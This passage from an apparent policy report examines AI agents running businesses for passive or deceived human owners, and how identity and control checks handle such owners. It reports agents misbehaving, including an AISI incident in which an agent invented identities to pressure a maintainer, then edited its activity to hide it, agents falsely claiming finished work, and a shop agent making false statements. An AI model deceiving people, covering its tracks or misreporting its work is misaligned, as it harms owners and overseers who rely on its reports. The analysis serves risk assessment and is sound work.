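Other mistakes affected people more directly. SFist's *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026) reported unequal pay within three weeks of the opening. Luna saw on the security cameras that an employee was using a phone during a quiet spell, and tightened the phone rules in the staff handbook. Petersson told NBC News that this felt "dystopian". *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, classed the false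 statements and the surveillance as harms that had already happened.

The Next Web reports that in June two members of a Boston hospital's digital psychiatry division tried to buy mugs. Customers order by speaking to the agent, Luna, on a telephone, but Luna was offline. Andon Labs had an employee on duty in the shop, but he could not sell them a mug because that authority lay with Luna and nobody had authorised him to take payment. The sale took about two weeks of emails, with failed payment links and contradictory instructions, and the mugs arrived broken.

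The employees did correct Luna in smaller ways. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relays a clerk's comment to *IEEE Spectrum* that he almost felt he was running the shop himself, alongside an AI with a checklist. He sometimes ignored an instruction to check something in the back because it would leave the sales floor unattended. He still called Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility about time off, but another employee told Pirate Wires that his boss was "a damn near non-entity".

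Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm run by an AI agent called Mona. Willison (2026) relays in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, then suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven. The staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode.

These employees noticed things and sometimes refused, which was part of the hotel manager's work in the investor's example. Identity checks don't cover them, because they neither own the business nor hold an office in it. An online shop like Tern Hill may have no employees at all, so an egg order there would go through.

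#### The dismissal

In August 2026 Andon Labs announced that Luna had fired somebody, possibly the first time an AI boss had done so. OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026) described it the same way, in a summary that the OECD's monitor labels as AI-generated. But Luna acted much less independently than these accounts suggest. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. It issued warnings and arranged extra training, but took no action on the employee's contract.

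Andon Labs eventually asked Luna to look up its own policy and judge whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna first proposed a formal warning and recommended dismissal only after further guidance, according to MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store*. Humans at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. "Luna needed a nudge from us," the company wrote in an account quoted by Pirate Wires.

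Luna decided on the shop's staff, stock and prices without anyone suggesting which ones to choose. Those are consequential decisions for a shop, so The Next Web goes too far in concluding that every decision of consequence so far has followed a human prompt. But the dismissal does show that the owner could see a problem the agent had stopped acting on and knew how to intervene. Petersson thought a human boss would probably have fired the employee much sooner.

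#### The money

Andon Market had lost about $13,000 by late April, and Luna calculated that it needed to take in roughly $500 a day to break even. Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. By September the original $100,000 had fallen to $60,000 and revenue was far below the cost of running the AI model, according to Slashdot's summary of a visit by an SFGate reporter, who was the only customer when he walked in.

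Sceptics doubt that the shop was ever a business. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for it beyond marketing Andon Labs. The company says it wants to learn how much autonomy an AI can responsibly hold, while "monitoring every interaction".

Andon Labs is an unusual owner because it can afford to lose money in exchange for publicity or data, and its business is studying the agent. An ordinary owner who lost $40,000 in five months would probably close the shop, and one who made money would have little reason to read the logs. The case shows that an agent can make most of a shop's routine decisions while a company holds the lease, the accounts and the payroll, but it provides little evidence of how well an inattentive owner would fare.

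Agents had also become better at running businesses. In Andon Labs' earlier project with Anthropic, an agent called Claudius ran a small office shop, let customers talk it into discounts and gave away a tungsten cube. In a second phase, with a newer model and better tools, the loss-making weeks largely disappeared, according to The Next Web, though the agent remained naive about contracts and impostors. If agents keep improving, more owners will find it profitable to let them run a business unsupervised.

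### Businesses run for other owners

In September 2026 Andon Labs began offering Pion, the software behind its shops, to outsiders. Pion gives persistent agents access to email, a phone, banking and a browser so they can run an organisation. Slashdot describes it as a research preview with a waiting list. Most of its users will not have a team of researchers watching the agent, so they would be more like Ruth than Andon Labs is.

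Polsia, another start-up, already sells something like this by subscription and says it runs thousands of small companies. If the figure is accurate, it matters far more than one shop on Union Street. But Polsia's founder has also said that about half of subscribers cancel in the first month. A running total of companies created would still include theirs, along with any that never sold anything, so it is a poor guide to how many companies agents are running now.

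It is also unclear who the verified holder of each payment account is. In one common arrangement, each business has its own account, connected to a platform. Stripe, a payment firm, has general terms for such accounts that make the account user responsible for customer service, refunds, receipts and registering the legal entity. If Polsia's subscribers hold such accounts, each of them is in Ruth's position, because the payment firm has identified the subscriber, who is responsible for a business that an agent runs. If Polsia collects the money in its own account and passes on a share, the payment firm has identified Polsia, and the subscriber may not have gone through such a check. Stripe's general terms do not show which arrangement Polsia uses.

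Another vendor, Meow, is more explicit about the human's role. Its *Why Every AI Agent Should Have Its Own LLC* advises businesses to form a separate company for each agent, so that one agent's mistakes do not endanger the rest. The customer answers four questions in a chat with an AI model: what type of company to form, in which state, under what name, and who the beneficial owner is. The customer then verifies their identity through Plaid, a fintech firm. According to Meow, the company exists and has a bank account and a card fifteen minutes later.

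Meow's procedure quickly verifies a named person. But somebody who follows the advice and runs twenty agents will own twenty companies, probably through a parent company, and each company's form can truthfully name that same person. A bank that holds only one of the forms has no reason to question whether the owner has time to supervise all twenty companies.

This evidence doesn't show how many businesses agents run for passive owners. Andon Labs chose its cases for people to watch, and Polsia and Meow have products to sell. A bank couldn't easily provide the number either, because the forms described earlier have no question about whether an agent runs the business.

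### The company in Ohio

ClawBank, a project that builds financial tools for AI agents, claimed in May 2026 that its agent Manfred had formed an American company without any direct instruction, and cited a registration for Aineko LLC in Ohio, according to JBizNews. Manfred had also obtained an employer identification number, the tax number that American businesses use. BlockEden.xyz's *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026) adds that the agent opened an insured bank account in the company's name and planned to start trading cryptocurrency by the end of the month.

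If this happened as described, it looks like the last of Knobel's four cases, a company that AI both registers and controls. Either the identity requirements failed or the paperwork named a human.

The second explanation is more likely. The US Internal Revenue Service requires an application for an employer identification number to name a "responsible party", who must be an individual unless the applicant is a government body. The bank also needs a person's name for the control prong. BlockEden.xyz writes that Manfred supplied the customer-identification information the law requires, but doesn't make clear whose information it was. An agent has no date of birth or Social Security number. If the tax number and bank account are genuine and the information was true, both applications included at least one living person's details.

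It is not established whose name is on the Aineko filing, or in what capacity. The obvious candidate is Justice Conder, the developer behind ClawBank. According to the blog Rentier Digital, he signed as the company's legal guarantor. This is weak evidence, and even if it is right, it would not show that he owns or manages the company, because a guarantor only promises to answer for a company's debts. The state's record might not identify the owner either, since Ohio, like Delaware, does not ask for owners' names when someone forms a limited liability company.

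The claim that Manfred acted independently is supported mostly by ClawBank's own account. Conder told CoinDesk that this was "to the company's knowledge" the first time an agent had both initiated and completed the formation of its own corporation. Claw Times, which carries his statement, reports that no human told Manfred what to do at any step. Gadget Review's *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet* is more cautious, saying that the agent "purportedly" acted without direct human intervention.

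Even by ClawBank's account, somebody built Manfred, connected it to the government's online forms and presumably gave it a person's details to enter. Filling in a form without step-by-step instructions is only Knobel's second case, automated registration. The more interesting questions about Aineko are whether Manfred went on to trade, with whose money, and whether Conder or anyone else could stop it. Until somebody documents the answers, the safest reading is that an agent filled in the forms using an identity supplied by a human.

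ClawBank has since turned the episode into a product, according to *Responsibility Gap*, an article by the software firm Redwerk. Customers can form a company with a tax number and put an agent in charge of it from the first day. These customers are passive owners of the kind already described, and their paperwork can be truthful. The product matters more than the stunt because it does not require an agent with no human behind it.

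### How closely people supervise agents

These cases show what owners can delegate, but not how closely they keep watching the agent. The best measurements of that come from programmers. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic studied how people use Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software on the user's computer. New users let it act without asking for approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40 percent.

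That looks like the shift from approving each action to approving only exceptions. People may make it because they have learned which actions are safe, or because they have become bored. Anthropic found some support for the first reason, since experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They seem to have moved from checking everything in advance to watching and stepping in.

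Ruth could do the same, but she would find it harder. A programmer is often at the screen while the agent works and can run the code to see whether it is broken. Ruth is asleep when the orders at Tern Hill go out, and the lampshade scorches in a customer's living room, where she can't see it. An owner who has stopped approving things in advance needs another way to learn that she should step in.

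Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself, and research suggests that it leads people to miss problems. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task, some with a computer that alerted them to problems and some without. When the computer failed to raise an alert, the students who had it missed about 41 percent of the problems, although the gauges showed them plainly. Students without the computer missed about 3 percent. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), reviewing the research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, found the same weakness in experts and concluded that practice alone does not overcome it.

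Owning a shop for years is very different from watching gauges for an hour, as the students did. The owner has her own money at stake, which should make her more careful. But she also has other things to do, and if the agent does not mention the scorched lampshades, she is in the same position as the students whose computer gave no alert, except that she would have to log in to check.

Andon Labs was far better placed than Ruth to catch mistakes. It kept the logs, had employees in the shop and made its living from finding such failures. Even so, an employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts before the company asked Luna to look up the attendance policy. Andon Labs may have held back for the sake of the experiment, which would be reasonable for a research company. Ruth would have no such reason to hold back, and no employee to tell her that the agent had forgotten its own rules.

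## Owners who are deceived about who or what runs the business

Unlike a passive owner, a deceived owner is wrong about who runs her business or what it does, although the bank has identified her correctly. Suppose that, instead of connecting the agent herself, Ruth had met a man online who called himself Martin Hale and said he had worked in the lighting trade for ten years. He suggested that she own a lampshade company while he ran it from Lisbon for a share of the profits. Ruth formed Tern Hill, opened both accounts and gave Martin access to them. Everything she wrote about herself was true. But Martin does not exist, and an AI agent writes his messages. A criminal may have set the agent to work, or it may be acting for no human at all, as in the sort of case METR described.

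Deceiving an owner differs from identity fraud, in which the identity check itself fails. If a thief opens an account with Ruth Abney's stolen passport, the bank mistakes the thief for Ruth. If somebody invents Ruth Abney, the bank records a person who does not exist. Better document or face checks might have stopped either fraud. A complicit front applies in her own name and passes the identity check, but she knowingly hides somebody else. She usually has to lie about who owns or controls the company, and somebody may catch her lying, whereas a deceived owner believes what she tells the bank.

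| Case | Person named on the form | What that person knows | Would a perfect identity check stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen identity | Real, but somebody else is applying | Usually nothing | Yes |
| Invented identity | Does not exist | Not applicable | Yes |
| Complicit front | Real, and applying herself | That she is hiding somebody else | No |
| Passive owner | Real, and applying herself | That an agent runs the business | No |
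| Deceived owner | Real, and applying herself | Something false about who runs the business or what it does | No |

### What the owner gets wrong

The identity check does not depend on what Ruth believes about Tern Hill, so a false belief cannot make it fail. The rest of due diligence might expose her mistake, depending on what it is.

Ruth may be wrong about who gives the instructions, as she is when an agent poses as her partner, Martin. If she named Martin under the control prong, the bank would ask for his details, and the agent would have to forge them. But the bank needs only one name there, and Ruth can truthfully give her own because she is the sole owner and can lock Martin out whenever she likes. The agent therefore has a reason to suggest that she name herself, and if she does, Martin never appears on the form.

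Ruth may instead be wrong about what the business does. Tern Hill might sell a few lampshades while most of the money passing through its account comes from fraud victims. When the bank asks what the business does, Ruth says it sells lampshades and believes this is the full answer. The bank has a better chance of discovering this deception, because the payments will not look like those of a lampshade shop. But it would do so through later monitoring, and the business would still pass the identity check.

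Ruth may also know that an agent runs the shop but be wrong about what it is doing. In the original version of Tern Hill, the agent might report that it has refunded everyone whose lampshade scorched when it has refunded nobody. This mistake begins long after the account opens. Ruth had no false beliefs about her business when she signed the form, so the bank would have found nothing wrong even if it had questioned her closely.

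### Unread reports and unasked questions

Now suppose the agent sends Ruth a sixty-page report every week. On page 41, the agent accurately states that Tern Hill has started selling gift cards, which now bring in most of its revenue. Ruth does not read that page and still believes she owns a lampshade shop. She fits the definition of a deceived owner, although nobody has lied to her.

That result is awkward, since "deceived" suggests a deceiver. But the definition depends on what the owner believes, which is what matters to the bank. If it called Ruth, she would give it the wrong answer in good faith. If she had no view about what the shop sold, she would be a passive owner. The remedy, however, depends on the cause of her mistake. A one-page summary would correct Ruth's belief, but it would do nothing for an owner whose reports are false. An agent could also mislead an owner without writing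 a false sentence, by padding its reports because longer ones draw fewer questions.

An owner who suspects something but doesn't ask is harder to classify. Suppose Ruth notices that Martin always has a reason to avoid video calls, but she doesn't ask him about it because the money is good. She is not fully deceived, because she no longer firmly believes that he is who he claims to be, but she also doesn't know that he is an AI.

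Agencies that deal with money mules, people who move illegally acquired money on somebody else's behalf, already have a category for her. FinCEN's definitions, which the law firm Venable (2020) quotes, divide mules into three types:

- **Unwitting or unknowing:** a person who is unaware of being part of a larger criminal scheme.
- **Witting:** a person who ignores obvious red flags or is wilfully blind to what the money movements mean.
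- **Complicit:** a person who is aware of the role and takes part in the scheme.

"Witting" is a slightly misleading label, since it includes people who have avoided finding out. The suspicious Ruth is therefore witting, while the Ruth who trusts Martin completely is unwitting. *Lived experiences of money muling* (Jeffreson, Pickles and colleagues, 2026), a study for the British Home Office, uses much the same scale but reserves "unknowing" for people whose accounts criminals have taken over without their knowledge, for instance through identity theft. The British usage is better for this report because it separates people whose identities were stolen from people who were deceived.

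People also move along the scale. According to *Money Mules*, a guide from IC3, the FBI's internet crime centre, witting mules generally begin as unwitting ones, and some keep opening accounts after bank staff have warned them. Jeffreson and colleagues found that mules often overlooked their own suspicions, especially when they trusted the recruiter or thought they had a real job. Ruth could go from deceived to wilfully blind within a month, and her form would be no less accurate.

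### How many mules are deceived

Money mules are the closest human precedent, and they can also be company owners. IC3 says recruiters may ask people to open an account in the name of a business they have created, and it advises the public to refuse any job that involves opening a business bank account.

Official totals do not show what share of mules are deceived. In one international operation, which ran from mid-September to the end of November, police detected 8,755 mules and 222 recruiters and arrested 2,469 people, according to OCCRP's *Thousands Arrested in Global Crackdown on Money Mules*. Investigators said that some mules may not know they are committing a crime and that others are fully complicit. Kingston, Cooper and colleagues, who studied mules for the British group We Fight Fraud, date that operation to 2022 and report 10,759 mules and 1,013 arrests for 2023. Arrests fell from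 28 percent of the number of mules to 9 percent in a year. Mules' knowledge is unlikely to have changed that much, so arrests are a poor measure of how many knowingly took part.

Criminal cases will under-represent deceived people, who are the least likely to end up in court. Singapore's police investigated more than 19,000 mules between 2020 and 2022, but prosecutors brought only 236 cases, according to the Singapore Police Force's *CDSA CMA Bill Amendments Overview Infographics*. In *Second Reading of the CDSA and CMA Bills*, the minister Josephine Teo blamed the need to prove that a mule knew, or had reasonable grounds to believe, that the money was linked to crime. After a phishing scam against customers of the bank OCBC, prosecutors could charge only 9 of 120 suspected mules. These figures show that knowledge was hard to prove, but they don't establish that the other 99 percent of Singapore's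 mules were innocent. US agencies also vary their response. NAAG, the association of state attorneys general, places mules' knowledge on a spectrum and argues that where a mule falls on it should determine the response, including whether to prosecute.

Surveys give a better idea of how people come to be deceived, though not of how many are. Jeffreson and colleagues surveyed 208 people who had shown some willingness to move money for others. Of these, 99 had done so, in 251 activities. The request came from somebody the person knew, online or offline, in 80 percent of those activities. The sample was not representative. The researchers also had difficulty finding money mules to interview, with 159 initial contacts leading to nine interviews, all with unwitting mules.

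A 2024 poll of 2,233 British adults makes it believable that people can be sincerely mistaken about whether an arrangement is legal. The poll described an invented woman, Aisha, who takes a job as a "money transfer agent" and, on her employer's instructions, opens a new personal account for the transactions. Only 41 percent of respondents recognised this as illegal, while 30 percent thought it was legal and 28 percent did not know. An owner who has agreed to let a partner run an online shop has even less reason to think she is doing anything wrong, because that arrangement is usually lawful.

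Kingston and colleagues interviewed six former mules, and at least two had registered a company and opened its bank account for somebody else. One of them, Simon, registered what he vaguely recalled as a graphic design or website business, then sold the account details to a man who took full control. Simon was young and knew little about companies or the legal consequences, but he knew that the company was fake and that he would not be running it, so he was not deceived in the sense used here.

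Adam, another interviewee, is a closer example of a deceived owner. He answered a social media advertisement for what he believed was a job, and a man then phoned him at the same time every day and answered all his questions. Adam later said that the red flags had been there and that he had gone in blind. He was left with debts and faced threats. Building his trust through daily calls took a human recruiter considerable effort, but an AI agent could send patient, punctual messages to hundreds of people at once.

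### Directors who may not have known

The most useful precedent for companies is a British tax fraud. HMRC's *Mini umbrella company fraud* describes how organised crime groups split the workforce of one employment company among many small ones. The groups can then claim tax reliefs meant for small businesses, or let the companies run up tax debts and close them. Computer Weekly reported in 2021 that a BBC investigation had counted more than 48,000 such companies over five years. Each began with a British director who was recruited through a private Facebook group and paid to head the company briefly. The director then resigned, and a person in the Philippines took over.

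These directors were real people acting under their own names, so they would have passed an identity check. Whether they knew about the tax fraud is less certain. Comsure's *MUPPET DIRECTORS INVOLVED IN “MINI UMBRELLA COMPANY” FRAUD* describes two of them, Donna and Kelly, as knowing nothing about it. A tax tribunal considered the question in a case involving Elphysic and other companies, in which HMRC, the tax authority, put the loss at £260 million. According to a summary by the tax news site VATupdate, HMRC did not prove that the directors knew about the fraudulent use of the companies' VAT registrations, but the tribunal still upheld HMRC's decisions to deny the companies the benefits. The tribunal therefore accepted that a fraud took place without finding that the people named as directors knew of it, though this doesn't establish that every director was innocent.

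According to Comsure, the organisers hired British directors because HMRC had at first responded to the fraud by limiting the tax incentives to companies that had them. The rule created a demand for people who met its requirement. Stricter identity checks could have the same effect, because anyone, human or AI, who can no longer use a forged passport would need a real person with a genuine one.

In her closing speech on the Singapore bills, Teo discussed a 19-year-old who answered a job advertisement and gave an employer he had never met control of his bank account and his login for government services. Neither he nor anyone checking his identity would have learned who the employer was, and the records would look the same if the employer had been an AI agent.

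### Whether AI agents deceive people in these ways

#### False identities

The clearest evidence that an agent can play somebody like Martin comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems. In July 2026 it set several models a cybersecurity challenge, which they attempted 122 times. AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, describes 10 attempts in which agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

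In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source software project. It researched the volunteers who maintained the project, created several fake identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make that activity look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused to approve the code. AISI had never told the agent to deceive anyone, and attributed the deception to the agent's persistence with a difficult task.

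AISI had also made the behaviour more likely by giving the agents open internet access and switching off the developers' misuse filters. In some attempts, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that the challenge had no solution within the rules. AISI could not establish how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

Even with these caveats, an agent invented people and used them to try to influence a person without being told to, which is a large part of what Martin does. The rest of Martin's task is harder. The maintainer only had to approve some code, and the episode lasted four days, whereas Ruth would have to keep believing in Martin for months. But the maintainer's job was to be suspicious of what strangers sent him, and Ruth would have no such duty towards a promising new business partner. Invented people were also good enough for a software site, where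 anyone can open an account without showing a passport. At a bank, the agent would have needed a real person such as Ruth to pass the identity check.

#### Persuasion

Martin would also have to talk Ruth into forming the company. In one experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), from AISI, the University of Oxford and elsewhere, had AI systems and elite competitive debaters try to change people's views on British policy in text conversations. The AI systems moved opinion 4.6 percentage points further, even though the debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000.

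The experiment on charitable giving is more relevant because opening a company is an action rather than an opinion. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after chatting with an AI system or a professional fundraiser. Compared with a chat about something else, the fundraisers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. People in the opinion experiments were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Whether they felt that their partner had lied had almost no relationship to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

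Giving away 21 pence is a much smaller commitment than putting one's name on a company. The AI's influence on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after typically ten months, and after about four and a half months the researchers could detect no effect on a new decision to donate. The fading would matter less to Martin than it seems, because he needs Ruth to sign only once and can write to her every day afterwards.

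An AI agent posing as a human business partner would have to write shorter messages and reply more slowly to avoid suspicion. The AI systems that Hackenburg and colleagues tested replied in under a second with messages of nearly 300 words, and the researchers attributed the systems' advantage over human debaters largely to the number of factual claims they could fit in. When the AI was restricted to messages of human length at human speed, it did no better than debaters the researchers had coached. An agent passing as human might therefore be about as persuasive as a champion debater with practice, which would probably be enough to persuade many people.

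#### False reports to the owner

An owner who knows that an agent runs her business can still be wrong about what it is doing, because the agent may report work that it has not done. AISI's *RepliBench*, a 2025 set of tests for the skills an AI system would need to copy itself across the internet, recorded models claiming to have completed a task without having taken any action. In a milder example from a working shop, Luna invented an explanation of a tea that Andon Market did not sell. It is unclear whether such models mean to mislead anyone, but an owner who believes that her agent has sent refunds when it hasn't is wrong either way. AISI noted the behaviour as a problem for its testing and did not measure how often it would occur in a business.

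The 2026 incident is more worrying on this point because the agent changed its own record when somebody questioned it. It was hiding its activity from the software project, not from AISI. But AISI learned of the incident from its security team, which noticed unusual data leaving one of its systems, and not from the agent. Most shop owners have no security team, and at Tern Hill the agent keeps the correspondence that Ruth would need to reconstruct what happened.

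#### From these abilities to a deceived owner

None of this evidence documents an AI that, on its own initiative, deceived someone into owning a company for it. Anyone who expects such a case is extrapolating from an agent that invented identities in a test, AI systems that won donations in an experiment, and human recruiters who have persuaded people to open companies and accounts. All three happened, but nobody in these examples had to do all of these things together and keep up the deception for months.

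An agent might also have little need to deceive an owner. It might want a real owner because it could not forge one, and models did struggle with identity checks in AISI's tests in early 2025, but those results are now out of date. By that summer, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time across 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations, up from under 5 percent for the best model of early 2023. That is a combined score on simplified tasks, and it does not show how the models would do against a real bank. Either way, passive owners offer an easier route than deception, because people already hand genuine companies to agents voluntarily.

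Criminals who use AI agents to play Martin are the more immediate danger, since they already recruit people by hand and the agents would mainly save them labour. Jeffreson and colleagues found that talking to a friend or relative often helped mules to see that something was wrong, and Ruth might realise this too if her sister asked whether she had ever met Martin. But she might still believe he was human. She would then tell the police that a man in Lisbon had cheated her, and they would record a human suspect unless somebody traced the messages.

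## Nominee owners and the rules that test for real control

Companies had owners and directors in name only long before AI agents could run shops. A sceptic could therefore say that Ruth's case is nothing new and that lawyers and investigators already know how to deal with it. Courts can look past the registered director to whoever gives the orders. A few American contracting programmes go further and require owners to prove that they make the decisions themselves.

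### People who lend their names

A nominee follows the instructions of another person, called the nominator in the UAE central bank's *ML/TF Risks Legal Persons and Arrangements Pose to LFIs*. A formal nominee acts under a contract and often works for a firm that sets up and manages companies for a fee. An informal nominee, or "straw man", is usually a spouse, child, friend or business associate who has agreed to help, sometimes without a written agreement.

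The central bank describes formal nominees being used on a large scale. By 2010, a firm based in Vanuatu had registered about 2,000 companies in New Zealand for clients abroad. It supplied nominee shareholders and directors, including the New Zealand-resident director that the law required. Authorities suspected at least 73 of the companies of facilitating crime.

FATF studied such arrangements with the Egmont Group, a network of national agencies that analyse reports of suspicious payments. Their report, *Concealment of Beneficial Ownership* (2018), covers 106 cases, which the Egmont Group says came from 34 jurisdictions. Nominees appeared in "a large majority" of them, and informal nominees were a particular weakness. A nominee can also help somebody get round a court's ban on serving as a director. Governments supplied the cases because somebody had used a company to hide something, so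 they show how concealment works but not how common nominees are among ordinary companies.

The cases also support the sceptic on one important point. The hidden owners mostly kept some direct control while working through intermediaries. They had to get instructions to the nominee and money back from the company, and an investigator can follow both. Ruth receives no secret instructions, and the profits of Tern Hill go to her, so an investigator who follows the money from the lampshade shop will reach the person already named on the form.

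Ruth's legal position also differs from a nominee's. The central bank writes that a nominee has no real power to direct the company, whereas Ruth has all of that power but doesn't use it. Newer disclosure rules therefore don't reach her. NameScan, which sells screening software, says in its guide *What is a Beneficial Owner?* that FATF's revised standards require nominees to tell the company that they are nominees and who instructs them. Ruth could truthfully answer that nobody instructs her. The question would be more useful if Martin Hale had deceived her, because she might name him, and a bank that tried to verify him would find that he did not exist.

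In the 106 cases, criminals mostly used shell companies, which have no real operations, and less often used front companies, which do real business as cover. A likely reason is that running a real business takes a lot of work. This pattern may not last. If an agent can do that work cheaply, a functioning business becomes a more attractive disguise than an empty company, and a harder one for a bank to notice.

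### Looking for the person behind the director

Under section 251 of the UK Companies Act 2006, a shadow director is a person whose directions or instructions a company's directors are "accustomed to act" on. A de facto director, by contrast, openly does a director's job without having been validly appointed. Witney, in a paper on shadow directors' duties, traces the statutory definition to an Act of 1917.

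These labels let a court hold the person who was really in charge liable. For example, if a shadow director let a hopeless company go on trading, a court can order them to contribute to its assets, much as it could a registered director. The Act exempts people who only give professional advice, so an accountant does not become a shadow director merely because the directors always follow her advice.

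Suppose the British Ruth is the only director of Tern Hill Ltd. If her brother-in-law tells her what to sign and she signs it, he is a shadow director. If a criminal uses an AI agent to play Martin, the agent only passes on the criminal's instructions, and a court could treat the criminal as a shadow director once the police had found him. The law can deal with both cases because a human is behind the instructions in each.

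Now suppose Ruth connects the agent herself and approves whatever it proposes. She has become accustomed to acting on its suggestions, but under section 251 a shadow director must be "a person". That can include a company, since the section makes a partial exception for parent companies. An AI agent is neither a human nor a company, so on the ordinary meaning of the words it cannot be a shadow director.

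A court could look past the agent to the business that supplied it. A service that wrote the agent's standing instructions, and could change them at any time, would more plausibly be in control than the laboratory that trained the underlying model, which probably doesn't know Tern Hill exists. But supplying a general tool doesn't amount to telling the company what to buy, so in most cases the search would lead back to Ruth.

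A creditor who wants somebody to sue still has Ruth, because she is a director and the law already imposes duties on her. But the doctrine is little help to a bank that wants to know who makes the decisions, even when a human is hiding behind the director, because courts apply it after something has gone wrong, using evidence that a bank does not have when it opens an account.

### A test for veterans' firms

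The US government reserves some contracts for firms owned by service-disabled veterans, and in 2020 it aimed to spend at least 3 percent of its contracting money with such firms, according to *Pentagon Awarded $876M in Contracts Meant for Disabled Vets to Ineligible Companies* (2020). A company with no such owner can try to win one of these contracts by listing a disabled veteran as majority owner while its own people manage the firm and do the work. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, calls this a "pass-through". The veteran is then a nominee, and an examiner who checked only his passport and service record would find nothing wrong.

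The Small Business Administration (SBA) therefore has to judge control as well as ownership. Its rules are in the Code of Federal Regulations, under *What are the requirements a concern must meet to qualify*, and the test of control is 13 CFR 128.203. If Ruth were a disabled veteran and Tern Hill wanted to supply lamps to veterans' hospitals, she would have to show the following:

1. She owns at least 51 percent of the company directly, with no conditions that could pass the benefits to somebody else.
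2. She holds its highest office and, because it is a limited liability company, serves as managing member with control over all its decisions.
3. She has enough managerial experience to run a business of that size and complexity. She need not have technical expertise if she supervises the people who do.
4. She controls both the long-term decisions and the day-to-day operations.
5. She generally works full time during the company's normal hours. If she works less, the SBA assumes that she is not in control unless the company shows otherwise.
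6. No non-veteran controls the company, or has a business relationship with it that would make it very risky for her to use her own judgement.

Ruth meets the conditions on ownership and office as soon as she forms the company. The remaining conditions depend on what she does all day, which no bank has asked her. Some of them are hard to apply to a shop run by AI. Tern Hill takes orders at three in the morning, so it is unclear what its normal hours are. The company that supplies the agent might also count as a non-veteran on whom she depends too heavily, particularly if she could not fill any orders without it.

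The rule also counters the argument that Ruth controls Tern Hill because she can replace the agent whenever she likes. Under paragraph (g), a veteran's unused right to change a company's control or management does not by itself count as control, "regardless of how quickly or easily the right could be exercised". This holds for management and daily operations, but the SBA will treat a veteran as controlling the company's board if she sits on it and has enough votes.

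The SBA rule shows that a government can define control by what an owner does, and has done so in enough detail for officials to apply. It does not prove that the usual reading of control is wrong, because FATF has a different aim, which is to find the person at the top of a company. The SBA wants to stop somebody from collecting a benefit for work that others direct, so it has good reason to look at the work itself.

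### A test that includes an interview

A similar programme covers "disadvantaged business enterprises", small firms that compete for work on federally funded transport projects. Its rules, 49 CFR part 26 in the eCFR, require the owner to be "the ultimate decision maker in fact", regardless of what she has delegated. She must understand the business well enough to make sound managerial decisions. The firm must also show that she critically analyses what other people tell her and uses that analysis to make independent decisions. An owner who reads every document but signs whatever she is given would fail this test.

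Under the transport rule, the owner may delegate administration and the oversight of operations to someone else if she can fire that person on her own authority and if everyone who deals with the firm can see who answers to whom. Her delegates still need her consent for unusual purchases, substantial contracts and anything that affects the firm's survival.

Of the degrees of passivity described earlier, approving only exceptions comes closest to what this rule allows. If Ruth only read reports, she would fail. Even an owner who passed might miss the scorched lampshades, because a delegate may make routine purchases alone, such as a $440 order for forty shades. Andon Market would also have had trouble meeting the requirement about who answers to whom in the weeks when its homepage named Luna as the owner.

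Both tests are written as if the other decision-maker is human. The transport rule, for example, permits delegation to an "individual", which an AI agent is not. But an examiner can apply either test without finding the other decision-maker, because the result depends on whether the named owner decides. If Ruth does not, she fails, whether the decisions come from Daniel, a criminal or an agent. This makes the tests much better suited to an AI-run company than the law on shadow directors. They are also less precise, since a company with a good human manager may fail as well as one with no humans at work.

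A state agency that certifies a firm for the transport programme gathers evidence from several places:

- It visits the firm's main office, in person or by video, and any active job site.
- It interviews the owner, the officers and key staff, records the whole interview and reviews their work histories.
- It analyses the company's founding documents, minutes, loans, leases, payroll and bank signature cards.
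- It collects three years of tax returns and a declaration that the owner signs under penalty of perjury.

The agency has 90 days to decide after it receives all the required information, and may normally extend that once by up to 30 days. Certified firms file a new declaration every year and report important changes within 30 days. The agency may also visit them unannounced.

Of all this evidence, the interview is probably the most informative about someone like Ruth. An examiner could ask why Tern Hill changed suppliers in June, what the old one charged, and what customers have complained about since. She will have answers if she reads the complaints every Friday, but not if she hasn't logged in since the spring. National Law Review warns applicants that many companies have lost their chance of certification because of what they said during these visits.

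An owner can prepare for an interview, however, and an agent that knows everything about the shop could coach her very well. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) still required an on-site visit. The Transportation Department has since rewritten much of the programme (Federal Register, 2024), and an agency may now make the visit by video. A video visit costs less, but an agent could feed Ruth her answers on a second screen.

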